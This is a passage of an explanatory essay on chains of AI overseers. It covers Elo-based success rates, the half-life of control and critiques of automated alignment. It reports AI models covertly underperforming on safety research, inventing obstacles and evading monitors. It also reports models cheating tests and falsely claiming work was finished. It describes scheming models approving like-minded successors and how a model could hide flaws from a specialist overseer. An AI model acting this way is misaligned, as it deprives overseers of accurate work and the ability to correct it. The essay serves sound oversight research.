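For a ten-step chain to succeed 99% of the time, each step must succeed about 99.9% of the time, or at odds of roughly 1,000 to 1. Each tenfold increase in the odds requires another 400 points, so the overseer needs a 1,200-point lead at every step. If the overseer starts each step 200 points behind the system it oversees, it needs an advantage of 1,400 points to reach that lead.

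The standard for nuclear reactors is tougher, at least on paper. For the whole ten-step chain to fail only once in 10,000 attempts, each step could fail only once in 100,000, which takes a lead of 2,000 points. (The policy of the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, was not to base individual licensing decisions on its safety goals.)

Such rates would also be hard to confirm. To be 95% confident that a step succeeds more than 99.9% of the time, a developer would need about 3,000 trials without a failure. The reactor standard would require about 300,000 such trials per step, with test cases as hard as the real ones.

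The 1,200-point figure also depends on Elo's curve at rating gaps for which chess results provide little evidence. On the normal curve, which fits close contests almost equally well, a lead of about 880 points is enough for a 99.9% chance of success. The best step also shrinks as the overseer's advantage grows, instead of staying fixed at 174 points, and is about 70 points at an advantage of 1,200. The broad result holds on both curves, because a strong advantage still helps the overseer and an even contest still hurts its chances, but the exact step size and required lead are less certain.

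Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, apply the product rule to AI models doing long tasks and draw a more cheerful lesson from it. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, the number of steps it can complete with an overall success rate of *s* is about:

steps = ln *s* / ln *p*

A model that gets each step right 90% of the time can complete a task of between six and seven steps with a 50% chance of overall success. At 99% accuracy per step it can complete 69 steps, and at 99.9% it can complete 693, so a gain of less than one percentage point makes the task ten times as long. The same is true for a chain of overseers, where small improvements to an already good check would help a great deal. At the success rates in the oversight games, though, chains are short. Engels and colleagues estimate that, with the best number of steps, oversight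 across a total gap of 400 points succeeds between 9% and 52% of the time, depending on the game.

### Running the risk again and again

A chain that succeeds once may have to succeed again. Suppose developers go through the process at regular intervals of length *τ*, each attempt has the same probability *p* of failing, and any failure means losing control permanently. Engels and colleagues give the probability of still being in control after time *t*, and the half-life, which is the time at which that probability falls to one half:

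probability of control = (1 − *p*)^(*t*/*τ*)

half-life = *τ* × ln(1/2) / ln(1 − *p*)

They call *p* the Compton constant, after the physicist Arthur Compton. In a story they describe as apocryphal, Compton accepted the first nuclear test after colleagues estimated the chance of igniting the atmosphere at below 3 in 100,000.

| Chance that each attempt fails | Half-life in attempts |
|---|---|
| 27% (the eleven-step chain above) | 2.2 |
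| 10% | 6.6 |
| 1% | 69 |
| 0.1% | 693 |

With one attempt every three months, a 1% chance of failure per attempt gives a half-life of 17 years. For small risks, the half-life is about 0.69 × *τ*/*p*, where *τ* is the time between attempts and *p* is the chance that each one fails. Making attempts half as often therefore doubles the half-life, as does halving the risk of each one, so policies that slow the pace of attempts can help alongside better oversight.

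A developer might also extend one chain by adding stronger models at the top instead of starting new chains. With an advantage of 800 rating points and steps of about 180, the chance that the chain is still sound halves roughly every 4,500 points.

The formula holds only if *p* is the same every time, and a similar assumption about AI agents has already faced problems. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) suggested that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute that a task would take a human. The agent's half-life would then be the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. To succeed 99% of the time, it could handle only tasks about one-seventieth as long. The model was a reasonably good fit for data from METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents.

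In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord gave up the hypothesis that the failure rate stays constant during a task. Gus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data, and for every model the fitted failure rate fell as tasks went on. But two curves that fitted the data about equally well gave estimates that differed by a factor of 20 for how long a task could be at 99% reliability.

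Then Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, showed that curves of this kind can't establish whether the failure rate falls during a task. If each task has a constant failure rate but some tasks are harder than others, failures come early on the hard ones and the average rate appears to fall. Repeating the same task helps to distinguish this effect from a real fall in the rate. For five frontier models in one release of METR's data, Zhao's analysis suggested that the rate was neither constant nor falling, under assumptions that couldn't be tested with the data. In a later release, the result depended on how researchers had obtained the human times.

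The same mixture effect changes the half-life of control, because nobody knows *p*. Suppose *p* is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10%. The average is about 5%, for which the formula gives a half-life of 13 attempts. The true figure is 33, because if people are still in control after many attempts, *p* was probably low all along. After 50 attempts the chance of still being in control is 48%, compared with 7% from the formula with the average *p*. The long-run odds are therefore better than the formula suggests, but almost all the danger comes in the early attempts, when people have the least evidence about *p*.

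### What the multiplication takes for granted

Multiplying is correct if each figure is the chance that a step succeeds *given* that every earlier step succeeded. It is risky to assume that this chance equals the one researchers measure in a single isolated game. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that connections between real steps could compound errors or reduce them.

Each step in the eleven-step chain succeeds 97.2% of the time, so the whole chain succeeds 73% of the time if failures are independent. If they are not, the same rates could produce anything from 70%, if no two steps ever fail together, to 97%, if they all fail together. So when failures are rare, independence is already close to the worst case, provided that the measured rates hold in the real chain. If an unnoticed problem lowers the success rate at every step, the chain's success rate could fall below 70%.

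A single model's success rate can fall during a task. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each with a number attached, and asked them to keep a running total as they looked the words up. The models had the plan and all the information they needed, yet their accuracy fell as the task went on. When the researchers planted more mistakes in the record of earlier answers, the models made more mistakes. Larger models had the same problem, although models trained to reason before answering did not. In a chain of overseers, each step uses a different model, which need not read its predecessor's mistakes. It may still have learned from them if the predecessor supplied its training data.

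The formula also gives each model a single rating per role, so an overseer that is very good at finding bad code but very poor at spotting misleading arguments gets one number for both skills. It assumes equal spacing along the chain and a known, steady relation between general ability and skill at oversight. Each of these assumptions could be wrong in either direction, but a developer could at least test some of them before relying on the result.

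The harshest assumption is that a failed step can never be corrected. NIST's *How can you evaluate reliability from the "bottom-up"?*, part of a US government engineering handbook, presents the usual model for parts in series as a method for systems that nobody repairs. Similarly, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of errors in AI agents, treats multiplying success rates over a task as only a baseline because an agent can recover from a mistake.

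That study sketches a model with three states: sound, contaminated and failed. An error contaminates the work, and then the agent may recover or the damage may become final. If a contaminated chain of overseers had a 40% chance of recovering at each later step and a 10% chance of failing for good, it would recover from four errors in five, given enough steps. A 1% error rate would then do about as much damage as a 0.2% rate with no recovery. Clymer expects honest agents to make this kind of repair.

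The chance of recovering from a bad approval depends on what kind of model was approved. If an honest overseer approved a flawed model by mistake, it or another overseer might find the flaw later. But a scheming model that passes its check becomes the next overseer, and it has a strong reason to approve a successor that shares its aims. The people at the bottom of the chain could intervene only if they noticed, and they built the chain because they couldn't check the models at the top. For that kind of failure, it seems about right to treat one failed step as the failure of the whole chain.

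## The case that a chain inherits errors its first overseer cannot see

Small gaps and strong overseers help only with flaws that some overseer can recognise. Some critics of the chain think the worst flaws are ones that no overseer can recognise. In their account, the people at the start of the chain are wrong about something important and train the first model to share their mistake. Every later overseer then approves work that contains the mistake, because the work looks correct. Changing the number of steps in the chain would make no difference.

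Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and one of the first people to write about AI risk, put this objection to Clymer in the 2025 online discussion of Clymer's plan.

### Judges who reward the wrong answer

Yudkowsky asked how people who can't tell good alignment arguments from bad ones could end up with an AI whose arguments they can justifiably trust. Yudkowsky's example was Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker whose 2020 forecast put human-level AI around 2050, which Yudkowsky thought was wrong. Suppose Open Philanthropy wants an AI that would say so if this forecast had no good basis. It can train the AI only on its own material, and whenever it holds an essay contest about its own mistakes, the judges give the prize to someone who thinks the risk is even smaller. How could training on those judges' approval produce an AI with better opinions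 than theirs?

(The real forecast was less definite. As another commenter pointed out, 2050 was a median, and its author, Ajeya Cotra, gave a 15% chance of such AI before 2036.)

The damage depends on the kind of mistake the judges make. Suppose they are wrong on 10% of yes-or-no questions. If the errors are random, nobody can predict them, so a model does best by telling the truth, which wins approval 90% of the time. If the judges are wrong on the same 10% every time, a truthful model still wins approval 90% of the time, but a model that learns to predict their answers always wins approval. Training on approval then pushes the model towards telling the judges what they already believe, and a more capable model will be better at working out what that is.

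Yudkowsky accepts that people who can check a solution can often train a model to find one. But if the check is faulty, the model learns to exploit its faults. He thought MIRI would have the same problem if MIRI trained an AI on its own judgments.

Clymer agreed that training an AI to repeat people's current views on alignment would work much worse than giving people more time to think. The alternative is to train it on how people improve their views. Clymer would check whether a successor changes its mind in response to new evidence as reasonably as the most reasonable humans do. An AI that started with a bad forecast might then correct it. Cotra did something similar, later moving the median forecast to the early 2030s, though for a substantially less demanding milestone.

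This helps only if people who can't recognise a right answer can still recognise good reasoning. They often can, but the judges in Yudkowsky's contest presumably thought the winning essays were well reasoned.

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, summed up the plan as training an AI on tasks that are easy to check and hoping its skill carries over to judging whether the next AI will lead to a good outcome, which is not easy to check. Clymer called this roughly right, but added that the AI must not be faking its good behaviour, must look very competent and safe, and must seem likely to stay as safe as it would with people supervising it. Clymer thinks such an AI would do at least as well as people who had much more time.

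### The ladder of IQs

Yudkowsky also described a whole chain, in which people with an IQ of 60 control people with an IQ of 80, who control people with an IQ of 100, and so on up to 140, until the people at the bottom are "genuinely in charge" of a government and getting honest reports from it.

Each step in this hierarchy is 20 IQ points, or one and a third standard deviations, only a little more than the one standard deviation that Greenblatt suggests for each new generation of AIs. But the whole arrangement still seems absurd, because someone with an IQ of 60 would struggle to know whether the reports were honest. The comparison appeals to intuition and isn't exact. AI developers choose how to train a successor and can look inside it, whereas nobody designs the people on the next rung of a human hierarchy.

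Clymer accepted the picture but replaced "controlling" with "creating". The people at the bottom can't restrain the AIs at the top, but they could create a trustworthy successor, which could create another. A gap in intelligence then matters less, because each creator doesn't have to outwit its successor. But much more depends on how the first successor is made. If the people with an IQ of 60 give their successors a bad aim, those successors may competently pass it on.

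Yudkowsky expected this to go wrong immediately, because an AI that could successfully simulate him would be past the point where a mind starts to reflect on itself, and would become dangerous. Clymer largely agrees about where the danger lies and would not be surprised if this happened by default but, unlike Yudkowsky, thinks researchers can study the danger and work to avoid it.

### Removed faults and hidden faults

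An AI might plan to behave well for now and defect when it gets to build its successor. Clymer hopes overseers can detect such thoughts. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, asked what the developer should do after detecting one. Training the AI until the thought no longer appears might remove the plan, or it might teach the AI to hide it. The detector would find nothing in either case, and Habryka thinks hiding is more likely.

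Clymer suggested using one detector to check whether training against another had really worked, and replacing any detector that proved easy to fool. Habryka replied that developers mostly wouldn't know whether they had made progress or had just lost their signal, and called this more or less the core of the alignment problem. Clymer agreed that the work would be tricky and require some paranoia, but was fairly confident that careful experiments could make progress.

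*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* offers a partial answer, which is to keep the detector out of training. Suppose 10% of a developer's training ideas produce an aligned model, 90% of aligned models pass a test, and 90% of misaligned ones fail it. A misaligned model needs only a slight change to pass. If the developer trains models to pass, a model that passes is probably still only 10% likely to be aligned, because training has taught the misaligned ones to pass too.

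If instead the developer throws away each model that fails and starts again with another idea, the test keeps its value. Out of 100 models, nine aligned and nine misaligned ones pass, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. A second test with the same accuracy and independent mistakes would raise this to 90%.

That is a real gain, but it depends on generous assumptions. If only 1% of models are aligned, and they are just twice as likely to pass as the others, a model that passes has a 2% chance of being aligned. A reader of the post also objected that training ideas probably succeed or fail together. Suppose there is an even chance that 20% of the ideas work and an even chance that none do. On average 10% still work, but the first model to pass now has about a 35% chance of being aligned. The method is also expensive, because in the original example a developer would need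 an average of five or six complete training runs to get one model that passed, and would have to repeat this at every step.

### Safe parts and unsafe wholes

Clymer suggested that many copies of an agent that can do three months of work might together do the work of a six-month agent. Wentworth thought this plainly unworkable as a general method. Some computations have to run in sequence, so more copies don't speed them up much. Copies that work one after another can pass on only part of what they have learned. Splitting the work into tiny pieces avoids both problems, and in the extreme each copy could act as a single logic gate in a computer. But then the copies' good intentions don't affect what the computer does. Wentworth added that Ought, a research organisation, had tried roughly this experiment years earlier and it "did not work at all".

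Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, formally proves that a system made of safe parts can be unsafe when some abilities depend on several others being present together. Similarly, two keyholders can together open a vault that neither could open alone.

Rushby notes in *Composing Safe Systems* that investigations of failed systems often reveal unexpected interactions, in which one component does something surprising and the others react badly. Rushby adds that engineers can usually predict how a system will behave from its components and their connections, but safety-critical systems need those predictions to be right every time.

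So checking each copy separately can't guarantee that the team is safe, but that doesn't mean teams usually fail. A developer could test the assembled team. Clymer chose the team of copies because it was simple to describe, conceded that it was probably very inefficient, and expected AI agents to find better designs.

### How honest agents could mislead everyone

Every failure described in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* could happen with no schemer anywhere in the chain. The researchers, from the UK's AI Security Institute, start from the model in which agent N and its human colleagues assess agent N+1, and they grant that the first agent isn't scheming. They worry about an assessment that looks convincing but is wrong. They set aside deliberate sabotage and the case where the research fails and everybody knows it.

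Some research tasks, such as proving a theorem, are crisp, meaning that experts can agree on whether the result is right. Others are fuzzy, meaning that they lack clear criteria. A fuzzy task can still be easy to supervise. People are good at telling whether a photograph contains a bus, for example, even if they can't define exactly what a bus is. The dangerous tasks are fuzzy ones that people systematically misjudge.

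Alignment research has many fuzzy tasks because researchers cannot safely measure what matters, which is how a powerful AI acts when it could do serious harm. They use stand-ins, such as tests of honesty or signals from inside the model, and must then judge what the results imply about its behaviour elsewhere. At first, people would make most of the important judgments. Later, AI agents would invent new measures and assemble the safety assessments, while people would mostly read the results, as a funding body does with its grants.

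Suppose people trust a flawed honesty test too much. They reward research that relies on it, so agent 1 learns to rely on it. Agent 1 uses the test to assess agent 2, and perhaps designs an improved version with the same flaw. Agent 2 scores well, wins approval and uses the improved test on agent 3. All three agents might be acting in good faith, and every check would pass.

An error of this kind has a 100% chance of surviving each step, however small the steps are. Developers also can't detect the problem from a step's measured success rate, because they estimate that rate by planting flaws and counting how many the overseer catches, and they can plant only the flaws they think of. An overseer that catches 99.9% of the planted flaws might still have no chance of catching this error.

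Human researchers also make systematic errors, but the institute's researchers give several reasons to expect AI errors to be harder to spot. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that people notice. Agents may also make mistakes that no reviewer would look for. For example, an agent might give a test file a name that reveals to the model being tested that the test is about scheming, which a human researcher would be unlikely to do. Agents can also produce more research than people have time to review, and some of it may rest on arguments that people can't follow.

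They cite several results as evidence that current models make errors in research. Two come from impossible coding tasks, where Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing the task 29% of the time. Newer models have since replaced both models. These results show that models overstate their work, but somebody could check the answers in each case, so the results are weak evidence about errors that nobody can see.

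### Ten papers with one assumption

An assessment can also be wrong when every piece of research behind it is sound. If agent N has written ten papers, each giving some evidence that agent N+1 isn't scheming, how well they support that conclusion together depends on whether they could all be misleading for the same reason.

A made-up example shows how much this matters. Suppose there is an even chance that the new agent is scheming, and each paper is three times as likely to report a good result if the agent is not scheming. Ten independent papers with good results would cut the chance of scheming to about 1 in 59,000. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how AI models behave. The theory has a 10% chance of being false, and if it is false, a scheming agent would do as well in the papers as an honest one. The chance of scheming is then about 1 in 11, and another hundred papers based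 on the same theory would hardly change it.

Agents that share training data and methods are likely to share assumptions, and their human reviewers have biases in common too. Some shared assumptions are easy to find, such as when two papers use the same technique for looking inside a model. Others may become visible only when they turn out to be false. For example, if a new agent learns to interfere with its own training, every paper that relied on its being unable to do this is undermined at the same time.

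### Why trial and error may come too late

Science has recovered from shared mistakes before. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, until Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiment and Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity led them to give it up. The institute's researchers think such correction works well where hypotheses are easy to test, as in much of physics, and less well in fields such as psychology.

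Alignment is a harder case because testing the conclusion may mean deploying the AI. If the assessment was too optimistic, the first clear evidence could be a catastrophe. This also weakens Clymer's answer to the essay contest, since even an AI that is excellent at learning from evidence needs some evidence to learn from. Cotra could revise the forecast because AI progress kept producing public evidence that nobody had to risk a disaster to collect.

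People can practise oversight on weaker models, where mistakes do little harm and misalignment is often easy to catch, but the lessons may not carry over to models more capable than people. A chain of small steps should help a little, since each new model resembles one that people or trusted AIs have already studied. But an error might do no visible harm for many steps, then become dangerous once a model is capable enough to act on it.

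### A model that did worse work on safety

A capable overseer can also fail by not using its full ability. On 4 November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 16% of the graded items when told the work was research into making AI more capable, and about 10% when told it was safety research. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

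The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work, though OpenAI did not find the exact cause. OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right for many such tasks. With a refusal, people would at least have known that the work wasn't getting done.

A model's general rating could therefore overstate how well it will do its one job in the chain. A developer who judged GPT-6 Astra by its capabilities research would have expected it to complete about 60% more items on safety research than it did. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour, so further training won't necessarily remove a problem like this.

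OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour, but its staff had seen the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles, and the matched tasks showed how large the gap was. Comparing a model with itself can expose poor work that looks acceptable when read alone, but only on tasks that somebody can grade.

### What a better first overseer would fix

The objections based on Yudkowsky's essay contest and the ladder of IQs defeat only a chain that starts from a poor first overseer. If the people at the bottom could reliably tell good alignment research from bad, the contest would reward good essays, and the ladder would look less absurd because those people would recognize an honest successor when they made one. But Yudkowsky thinks no existing group is good enough, including MIRI.

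A chain that starts badly might still recover if a later model noticed the original mistake. That model would have to report it to overseers who believed the opposite, after training that had rewarded agreement with them. Recovery therefore depends on whether training rewards honest disagreement. Researchers could study this now with judges who don't know a subject well and experts who do, by checking whether a model tells the judges what the experts know.

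Other problems can arise at any step, even after a perfect start. If a trustworthy agent 5 trains a bad thought out of agent 6, it needs an independent way to check whether the thought is gone, just as people would. Copies of one model can share a mistake that no human ever made, and researchers can measure how often models share mistakes. Honesty alone also isn't enough to keep the chain going. According to *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, whoever approves agent N+1 as a researcher must also estimate whether others will be able to judge its research well enough to assess agent N+2.

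The lack of safe trial and error affects every chain, but it would also affect human researchers working alone. Clymer claims only that suitable AIs would handle the problem at least as well as people, so the dispute is over whether AI errors are harder to catch. The institute's researchers propose ways to test this. One is to give agents the records of research projects that finished after the agents' training data ends, and compare the agents' progress with what people achieved. Another is to have one team hide errors in a collection of papers and count how many get past a second team of reviewers who have AI help.

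## The case that skill is not one number

The chain formula gives each model one rating per role and assumes that rating differences add up. Researchers who study ratings in games have shown that this assumption can fail, and that Elo can then rank players in the wrong order. They were writing about chess, Go and StarCraft rather than overseers, but developers planning a chain would also use rating differences to predict how an untested pair of models will do.

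If three rock-paper-scissors players always play rock, paper and scissors respectively, each always beats one of the others and loses to the other. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) points out that Elo gives all three the same rating, so it predicts even odds for matches whose results are certain.

Ratings can also fail when the players don't beat each other in a circle. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time. Elo multiplies the odds, 1.5 to 1 each time, and predicts that A beats C 69% of the time. The true figure could be 61% or 95%, and A would still be the best player and C the worst. In both cases skill would be transitive but not additive, because the log-odds of A beating B and of B beating C wouldn't sum to the log-odds of A beating C.

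A simple game can break Elo's assumption that log-odds add. Hamilton and colleagues consider players who may choose only rock or scissors, with a coin toss to settle draws. Rock is the better choice, so a player's skill is how often they choose it. If three players choose rock 90%, 50% and 10% of the time, the first beats the second 70% of the time, and the second beats the third equally often. From those two results, Elo predicts that the first beats the third 84% of the time. The true figure is 90%, because in this game the margins over 50% add (20 points plus 20 points) rather than the log-odds.

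A different curve would repair that example. Other games can't be repaired by any curve.

### A transitive game that Elo ranks wrongly

*On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2023) describes a family of games with three players, in which player 1 narrowly beats both of the others and player 2 beats player 3 by a wide margin. For example, player 1 might win 55% of games against each opponent, while player 2 might win 95% against player 3. Player 1 is the best of the three because no other player has a winning record against every opponent.

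Elo ranks player 2 first because player 2 wins 70% of their games and player 1 wins 55%. When every pair plays equally often, Elo ratings settle where each player's predicted number of wins matches the actual number, so the player with the most wins gets the highest rating. Player 2 ends up about 77 points ahead, which implies that player 1 has a 39% chance of beating player 2, when player 1 actually wins 55% of their matches.

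If player 1 beats each opponent with probability *g*, and player 2 beats player 3 with probability *h*, the order comes out wrong whenever *h* is greater than 3*g* − 1. When *g* is 55%, this happens for any *h* above 65%. When *g* is above two-thirds, it can't happen, because *h* would have to exceed 100%.

Bertrand and colleagues propose giving each player two numbers, a strength *s* and a consistency *v*. In a transitive game, player *i*'s lead over player *j*, in rating points, is then:

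lead = *v*ᵢ × *v*ⱼ × (*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ)

The stronger player is always the favourite, but consistency decides by how much. A very consistent player reliably beats weaker opponents and reliably loses to stronger ones. These numbers reproduce the example above:

| Player | Strength | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 349 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 207 | 2.47 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 |

Player 1 is the strongest but so inconsistent that nearly all its matches are close. Player 2 leads player 3 by 2.47 × 1 × 207, or about 511 points, which gives player 2 a 95% chance of winning.

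With only three players, two numbers per player can fit any table of results exactly, so a good fit here proves nothing. The rating has to be tested on results it was not fitted to. Bertrand and colleagues hid a fifth of the results in tables from many games, most of them played by computer programs. On average, their rating predicted the hidden results better than Elo did, and the improvement was largest in games known for circular results. It was smaller on records of human StarCraft matches, where they had to constrain the extra numbers to stop them from fitting noise.

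### Splitting a table of results

Balduzzi and colleagues use a different method, which separates the results that ratings can explain from those they can't. It takes a complete table of win rates and has three steps:

1. Convert each win rate into a lead in rating points.
2. Average each player's leads, counting zero for the player against itself. That average is the player's rating, and the rating differences are the transitive part of the table.
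3. Subtract the transitive part from the original leads. The remainder is the cyclic part.

The table shows the split for two made-up games. In the circular game, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The transitive game is the earlier one in which A beats C 95% of the time.

| Game and pair | Win rate | Lead | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular, A against B | 67% | 120 | 20 | 100 |
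| Circular, B against C | 67% | 120 | 20 | 100 |
| Circular, A against C | 41% | −60 | 40 | −100 |
| Transitive, A against B | 60% | 70 | 194 | −124 |
| Transitive, B against C | 60% | 70 | 194 | −124 |
| Transitive, A against C | 95% | 512 | 388 | 124 |

In the circular game, A averages (0 + 120 − 60)/3, or 20 points, while B averages 0 and C averages −20. These ratings reflect A's slight tendency to do well but almost none of the circular pattern.

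The transitive game has a larger cyclic part than the circular game, although it contains no cycle. The name "cyclic" is slightly misleading, because this part of the table measures every departure from additivity. It produces an actual cycle only when it is large enough to outweigh the transitive part and reverse a player's advantage. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that Elo ratings can reproduce a table exactly if and only if the leads around every loop of three players sum to zero.

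Hamilton and colleagues compare the sizes of the two parts to measure how intransitive a game is. Their measure is above 1 when the cyclic part is larger. It is about 1.7 for the circular game and 0.6 for the transitive one.

Balduzzi and colleagues add a pair of numbers to each player's rating to predict results in games with a large cyclic part. They tested this on eight Go programs, seven of them versions of AlphaGo. Three of the eight formed a cycle, in which each tended to beat one of the other two and lose to the other. One relied on AlphaGo's value network, which judges who is winning, another on its policy network, which suggests moves, and the third was Zen, a rival program.

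| Match | Actual win rate | Elo | With two extra numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value network against policy network | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Policy network against Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen against value network | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo picked the wrong favourite in two of the three matches. (The 100% result also shows a practical limit of the three-step split. A perfect record has infinite log-odds, so researchers must either fit the table approximately or adjust the record first.)

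### Ratings that depend on who plays whom

Hamilton and colleagues prove that even when Elo's assumptions are false, there is exactly one set of ratings at which expected gains and losses balance, as long as the matches link all the players together. Ratings tend to stay near this balance point. But if results aren't additive, the balance point depends on which pairs play and how often.

The transitive game from the last section's table shows how large the effect can be. Each row gives the win rates that Elo would settle on if only the listed pairs played:

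| Pairs that play | A beats B | B beats C | A beats C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B and B–C | 60% | 60% | 69% |
| A–B and A–C | 60% | 93% | 95% |
| A–C and B–C | 93% | 60% | 95% |
| All three, equally often | 70% | 70% | 85% |
| True win rates | 60% | 60% | 95% |

In the first three rows, Elo is exactly right about both pairs that play but badly wrong about the pair that doesn't. Whenever the matches form a line or a tree, with no loops, the ratings reproduce every result that went into them. Once all three pairs play, no set of ratings can fit all three results, and the Elo ratings are a compromise that is wrong about each pair.

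*Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (Tang, Wang and Jin, 2025) gives a more alarming example with five players. Skill in their game is transitive in a strong sense: a better player does at least as well as a worse one against every opponent. Players 2 and 3 never meet. Player 3 earns its rating by beating player 5, the weakest, 99% of the time. Player 2 is linked to player 5 only through player 4, whom it beats 70% of the time, and player 4 beats player 5 just 51% of the time. Elo gives player 3 a 98% chance of beating player 2, although player 2 would win 60% of their games.

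Confidence intervals would not have exposed the mistake. When Tang and colleagues simulated 10,000 games, the intervals for the ratings of players 2 and 3 were narrow and far apart. These intervals show how much the ratings would change with another sample of the same matches, and another sample would contain the same gap.

Adding players can distort ratings too. If a second player who always chooses scissors joins the rock-paper-scissors group, rock wins two-thirds of its games instead of half, and paper wins only a third. Elo then ranks rock first and paper last, though nobody has become any better or worse. Balduzzi and colleagues warn about this kind of inflation, which could matter on a leaderboard where some companies enter many similar models.

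Elo is often the best tool available, even though one number doesn't fully describe skill. Tang and colleagues tested whether one unchanging number per player could explain the results in eight datasets, including chess, Go and Chatbot Arena, and rejected that hypothesis in all eight. Yet in six of them, Elo or a close relative predicted the next result better than more flexible ratings did. Players in those six datasets averaged between 39 and 201 games each, too few to estimate many extra numbers reliably. According to *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), a survey of the statistical model behind Elo, one rating per player leaves *n* − 1 numbers to estimate for *n* players, while a full table with one number for each pair has *n*(*n* − 1)/2. For 100 players, these come to 99 and 4,950.

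Developers of a chain could collect more data by running thousands of games between a dozen models, but that doesn't guarantee that rating each model with extra numbers will improve predictions. Chatbot Arena had over 23,000 comparisons per model, and the more flexible ratings still predicted no better than Elo.

### What a chain can rely on

Each overseer in a chain supervises only the next model, so developers who measure how often each overseer succeeds can use those success rates directly, whether or not ratings add up across larger gaps in skill. A ten-step chain has 11 participants and 55 possible pairings of a weaker overseer with a stronger model, but oversight has to succeed in only ten of them.

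Additivity matters when developers decide whether to use a chain at all. The earlier result that an overseer with no advantage does best to cover the whole gap in one jump assumed that rating differences add. In the 60% example, the weaker side wins 40% of the time at each of two steps, so a two-step chain succeeds 16% of the time. Elo predicts that a single jump would succeed 31% of the time. If the strongest player really beats the weakest 61% of the time, the jump succeeds 39% of the time, which makes it an even better choice. If the figure is 95%, the jump succeeds only 5% of the time, and the chain is about three times as likely to succeed. Developers would have to test the jump to know which option is better.

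Engels and colleagues measured single steps between many pairs of models and never ran a chain. One of their games used all 14 models in both roles, which gave 196 pairings. They summarised those results in 28 ratings, and then summarised the ratings in two fitted lines, one for Guards and one for Houdinis. Their estimates for chains assume that every model's rating falls on the line for its role. Someone could avoid that assumption for a chain built from the same 14 models by multiplying the measured success rates, but predictions for stronger models, including ones that don't exist yet, have to rely on the lines.

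Even if the lines are right on average, departures from them don't cancel out. The earlier eleven-step chain succeeds 73% of the time when every overseer has a lead of about 618 points. If about half the leads are instead 150 points higher and the rest 150 points lower, it succeeds only about 65% of the time, because a low lead adds more failures than a high one removes.

The general ratings that developers would use to space out their models, such as those from Chatbot Arena, have a similar weakness. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) explains that Chatbot Arena doesn't need votes on every pair of models, because its formula assumes transitivity and infers the missing results. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) found that the rule that odds multiply fails on this leaderboard for near-copies, such as dated versions of one model or successive generations from one company. A chain would probably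 consist of such models. For these pairs, people's direct votes between the old model and the new one should be a better guide than the difference between their published ratings.

### Specialists and unusual methods

Departures from additivity can also help overseers. In the Go example, the policy-network program had a higher Elo rating than the value-network program, but the value-network program won 70% of the games between them. Similarly, a model that is weaker overall might be very good at catching one particular stronger model.

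The same split works for a table with overseers on one side and the models they check on the other. Suppose two overseers catch flaws at these rates:

| Overseer | Flaws hidden in code | Flaws hidden in arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Code specialist | 76% | 24% |
| Argument specialist | 36% | 64% |

Both overseers succeed half the time on average, so Elo gives them equal ratings. It predicts that each will catch 56% of the flaws in code and 44% of the flaws in arguments, but both predictions are wrong for both overseers.

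Developers who measured each pair could assign each task to a specialist in it. If they found an overseer for each step of the eleven-step chain who performed 150 points above its rating there, the chain's success rate would rise from 73% to 88%. They would need to confirm the measurements on fresh cases, because the best of many results is often partly luck.

A model trying to escape can use the same information. If it knows that the code specialist will check its work, it can hide its flaw in an argument and face a 24% chance of being caught, whatever the overseer's average. Developers can defend against this by choosing the overseer at random. If they pick the code specialist 35% of the time and the argument specialist otherwise, the model faces a 50% chance of being caught whether it hides the flaw in code or in an argument. Balduzzi and colleagues base their rating method, Nash averaging,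 on the equilibrium of a contest like this one, partly because adding copies of a player then doesn't change the ratings.

Using both overseers on everything would be better still. If their misses were independent, together they would catch 85% of the flaws in code and 73% of those in arguments, though they would also raise more false alarms.

Intransitivity also means that an overseer might reliably catch the most capable model available but miss a trick that a much weaker model has learned from different training. Developers would not discover this if they tested the overseer only against the strongest models, so they would also have to test it against weaker models that work in different ways.

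## How much does a capability gap cost an overseer?

The chain formula depends on how quickly overseers and the models they check improve as general ability rises. Engels and colleagues measured this with 14 models, ranging from Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model with a Chatbot Arena rating of 1,103, to a version of ChatGPT-4o rated 1,377. On that leaderboard, a 274-point gap means people prefer the stronger model's answer about 83% of the time.

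In each game, the researchers had every pair of models play both roles. They turned the win rates into a Guard rating and a Houdini rating for each model. For each role, they then fitted a curve relating these ratings to the models' Arena ratings. The full curve is flat, then rises in a straight line, then is flat again. When the results showed only part of this shape, the researchers used a simpler fit. They chose between fits with a standard criterion that rewards accuracy and penalises extra parameters.

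### Counting to 21

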